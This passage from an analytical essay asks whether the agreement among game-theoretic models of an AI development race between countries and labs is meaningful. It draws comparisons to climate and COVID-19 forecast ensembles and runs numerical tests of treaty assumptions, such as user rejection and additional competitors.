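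Some of the dependence between climate models comes from shared computer code. *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma and colleagues, 2022) found that this problem was more pronounced in the CMIP6 generation of models than in the previous one. Race models rarely share code, but their builders read the same papers and borrow the same formulas. Nobody can calculate the correlation between these models' errors, because the outcomes that would reveal the errors haven't been observed. An analyst can still count shared origins. For instance, the earlier table of results for a treaty had seven rows, but three came from one contest model and two from one bargaining example.

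### Why successful forecasts are a different case

During the COVID-19 pandemic, an ensemble did earn people's trust. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected predictions every week from research groups, eventually more than 90 of them, and combined them into a single forecast. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) compared this forecast with 27 models whose teams had submitted forecasts consistently. They scored predictions of weekly deaths, nationally and by state, up to October 2021.

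The combined forecast was the most consistently accurate. The individual models' accuracy varied greatly from place to place and over time, and only about two-thirds of them did better than a simple baseline that projected recent deaths forward. Forecast errors were three to five times larger at 20 weeks ahead than at one week.

The evidence for the Hub's ensemble was its forecasting record, not agreement among the models. Every group predicted the same quantity, and the true figure arrived soon afterwards, so researchers could see whether the models' errors offset each other, and the groups could correct their models before the next forecast. Race models predict different quantities, and there are no completed AI races to score them against, so nobody can check whether their errors offset each other.

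### What race models have in common

Without a record, an analyst has to check whether the assumptions the models share are true. Most of the models assume a few players that each act as a single decision-maker, a finish line, payoffs that the players know, and a tradeoff between speed and safety. Fudenberg and Koh's models are among the exceptions. They have no finish line, so a result found both in them and in a contest with a finish line doesn't depend on the finish line.

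Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published by RAND, questions whether the AI race has a single finish line. Drawing on earlier analysts, the paper describes five races between countries: to develop AGI, to adopt AI throughout the economy, to dominate the global market for AI, to gain military and intelligence power from it, and to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. A country could lead in one and trail in another. The benefits of reaching AGI first would also arrive over time, and accidents and misuse would offset some of them.

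Suppose the first country to get advanced AI gains 10 a year from it but loses 5 a year to accidents. A second country starts two years later and also gains 10 a year, but loses only 3 because it is better prepared. Counting from the first country's start, the second overtakes it after seven years, and after ten years has a net gain of 56 to the first country's 50.

If the second country's advantage came from starting later, perhaps because it had learned from the first country's accidents, second place would be worth more than first. In Abraham and colleagues' model, accelerating would then not be worthwhile even if it carried no risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' contest, enmity would be negative and every team would take full precautions. The two models' agreement that rivals are tempted to cut corners therefore depends on their shared assumption that coming first is better. Jackson's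 argument casts doubt on this assumption but doesn't refute it, because the leader might be able to prepare just as well as the follower.

Jackson also questions whether there is a trade-off between speed and safety. Managing AI risks well could help a country in all five races by letting it keep more of the benefits. Some supporters of racing also doubt the trade-off, because they expect faster AI development to speed up safety research by giving researchers more capable systems to study and use.

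AI race models usually don't include the people who use AI as players. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) criticize existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all arms races. In practice, open and proprietary systems can exist side by side, and rival laboratories can share safety tests. The models also neglect whether users trust a product, and how scandals and institutions change what developers do. Han also helped to create the evolutionary race model, so the criticism comes partly from within the field.

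A small change to that model shows how much users could matter. In the original version, if the prize is near, unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast and their risk of a setback is 0.5, unsafe conduct spreads. Now suppose that users reject an unsafe winner's product with probability *t* and wait for a safe rival's instead. If both teams are unsafe, users have no alternative and accept what they get. By the same risk-dominance test as before, safe conduct spreads when

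1 + 2*t* > 0.75 × (3 − 2*t*),

which requires *t* to be above about 36 per cent. None of the 54 structures in the earlier ensemble includes users.

### The payoffs behind racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, challenge the payoffs. They start with a table that represents the case for racing and revise it three times. These are the payoffs to one country, and its rival's are symmetrical:

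| Stage of the argument | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Case for racing** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **Racing is more dangerous** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **The winner may not dominate** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Cooperation brings benefits** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision accounts for risks that would remain even if developers learned to make AI do what they intend, including misuse, preventive war and nuclear instability. The second reflects doubts that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others, since it might need a long lead and rivals could steal its models or sabotage its work. The third adds the gains from working together on safety. With these revisions, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt.

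In all four versions, a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. This result depends on the assumption that falling behind is the worst outcome, so agreement among the versions does not make it robust. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that a catastrophe such as human extinction could be worse than domination by a rival, but set the possibility aside. If such a catastrophe lowered the payoff for mutual racing to −1 and left the other payoffs unchanged, restraint in the final version would be best whatever the rival did. This holds only if a second racer adds to the danger. Otherwise the catastrophe would not affect the choice, as in Tan's model.

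The final table doesn't show that countries would choose restraint, either. Restraint is risk-dominant with these numbers because its payoffs average 2.5, while those for racing average 2. If mutual restraint were worth 3.5 instead of 5, the outcomes would stay in the same order, but racing would be risk-dominant. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on anything but the order of the payoffs.

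### Testing an agreement

An analyst can test an agreement by removing a suspect assumption and running the models again. In the earlier examples, a treaty that gave the loser half as much as the winner never made the outcome worse. One suspect assumption in the contest model is that the team with the highest score always wins. In the logistic contest, where luck also matters, these are the risks of disaster for two teams that know they are level:

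| Decisiveness | Enmity 0.9 | Enmity 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 11% |
| 10 | 78% | 56% |
| 50 | 96% | 91% |

Halving enmity reduces the risk in every row, though the reduction shrinks from 44 percentage points to 4. An analyst could now be more confident that the treaty's benefit doesn't come from modelling the race as unrealistically decisive, but would have learned nothing about the assumptions that both contests share.

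One of those is that the number of competitors is fixed. A treaty that rewards losers might encourage more countries or companies to compete. In Armstrong and colleagues' contest, with a maximum capability of 1 and each loser getting half as much as the winner, the risks would be:

| What each team knows | No treaty, 2 teams | Treaty, 2 teams | Treaty, 3 teams | Treaty, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
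| **Nothing** | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| **Its own capability** | 0.667 | 0.556 | 0.625 | 0.722 |
| **Everyone's capability** | 0.667 | 0.417 | 0.531 | 0.672 |

The treaty still helps if it attracts one new team. If it attracts three, it makes disaster more likely in every row, though only slightly when capabilities are public. The earlier examples agreed partly because none of them allowed new teams to join the race. Adding more models that fix the number of teams would have made the agreement look stronger without testing it.

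A similar mistake occurred in biology, where several models of evolution all implied that selection between groups, as opposed to individuals, has no effect. According to Kuorikoski and colleagues, the philosopher William Wimsatt traced this shared result to a bias built into all the models.

Disagreement can be more useful than agreement of this kind if the analyst can trace it to a specific assumption. For example, the models gave different answers about whether a worse disaster restrains racers, mainly because they made different assumptions about what a rival would do if a country held back. Stafford and Trager's pact was an exception to the treaty's good results because it relied on the leader's fear of a race. In both cases, the analyst knows which assumption to check against the behavior of real governments.

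The dispute over racing is partly of this kind too. Supporters of racing disagree with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum about whether a country with slightly better AI could dominate one that is close behind. Evidence about how quickly followers catch up, or how easily spies can steal a leading AI model, would help settle this, but running more race models that assume the winner takes everything would not.
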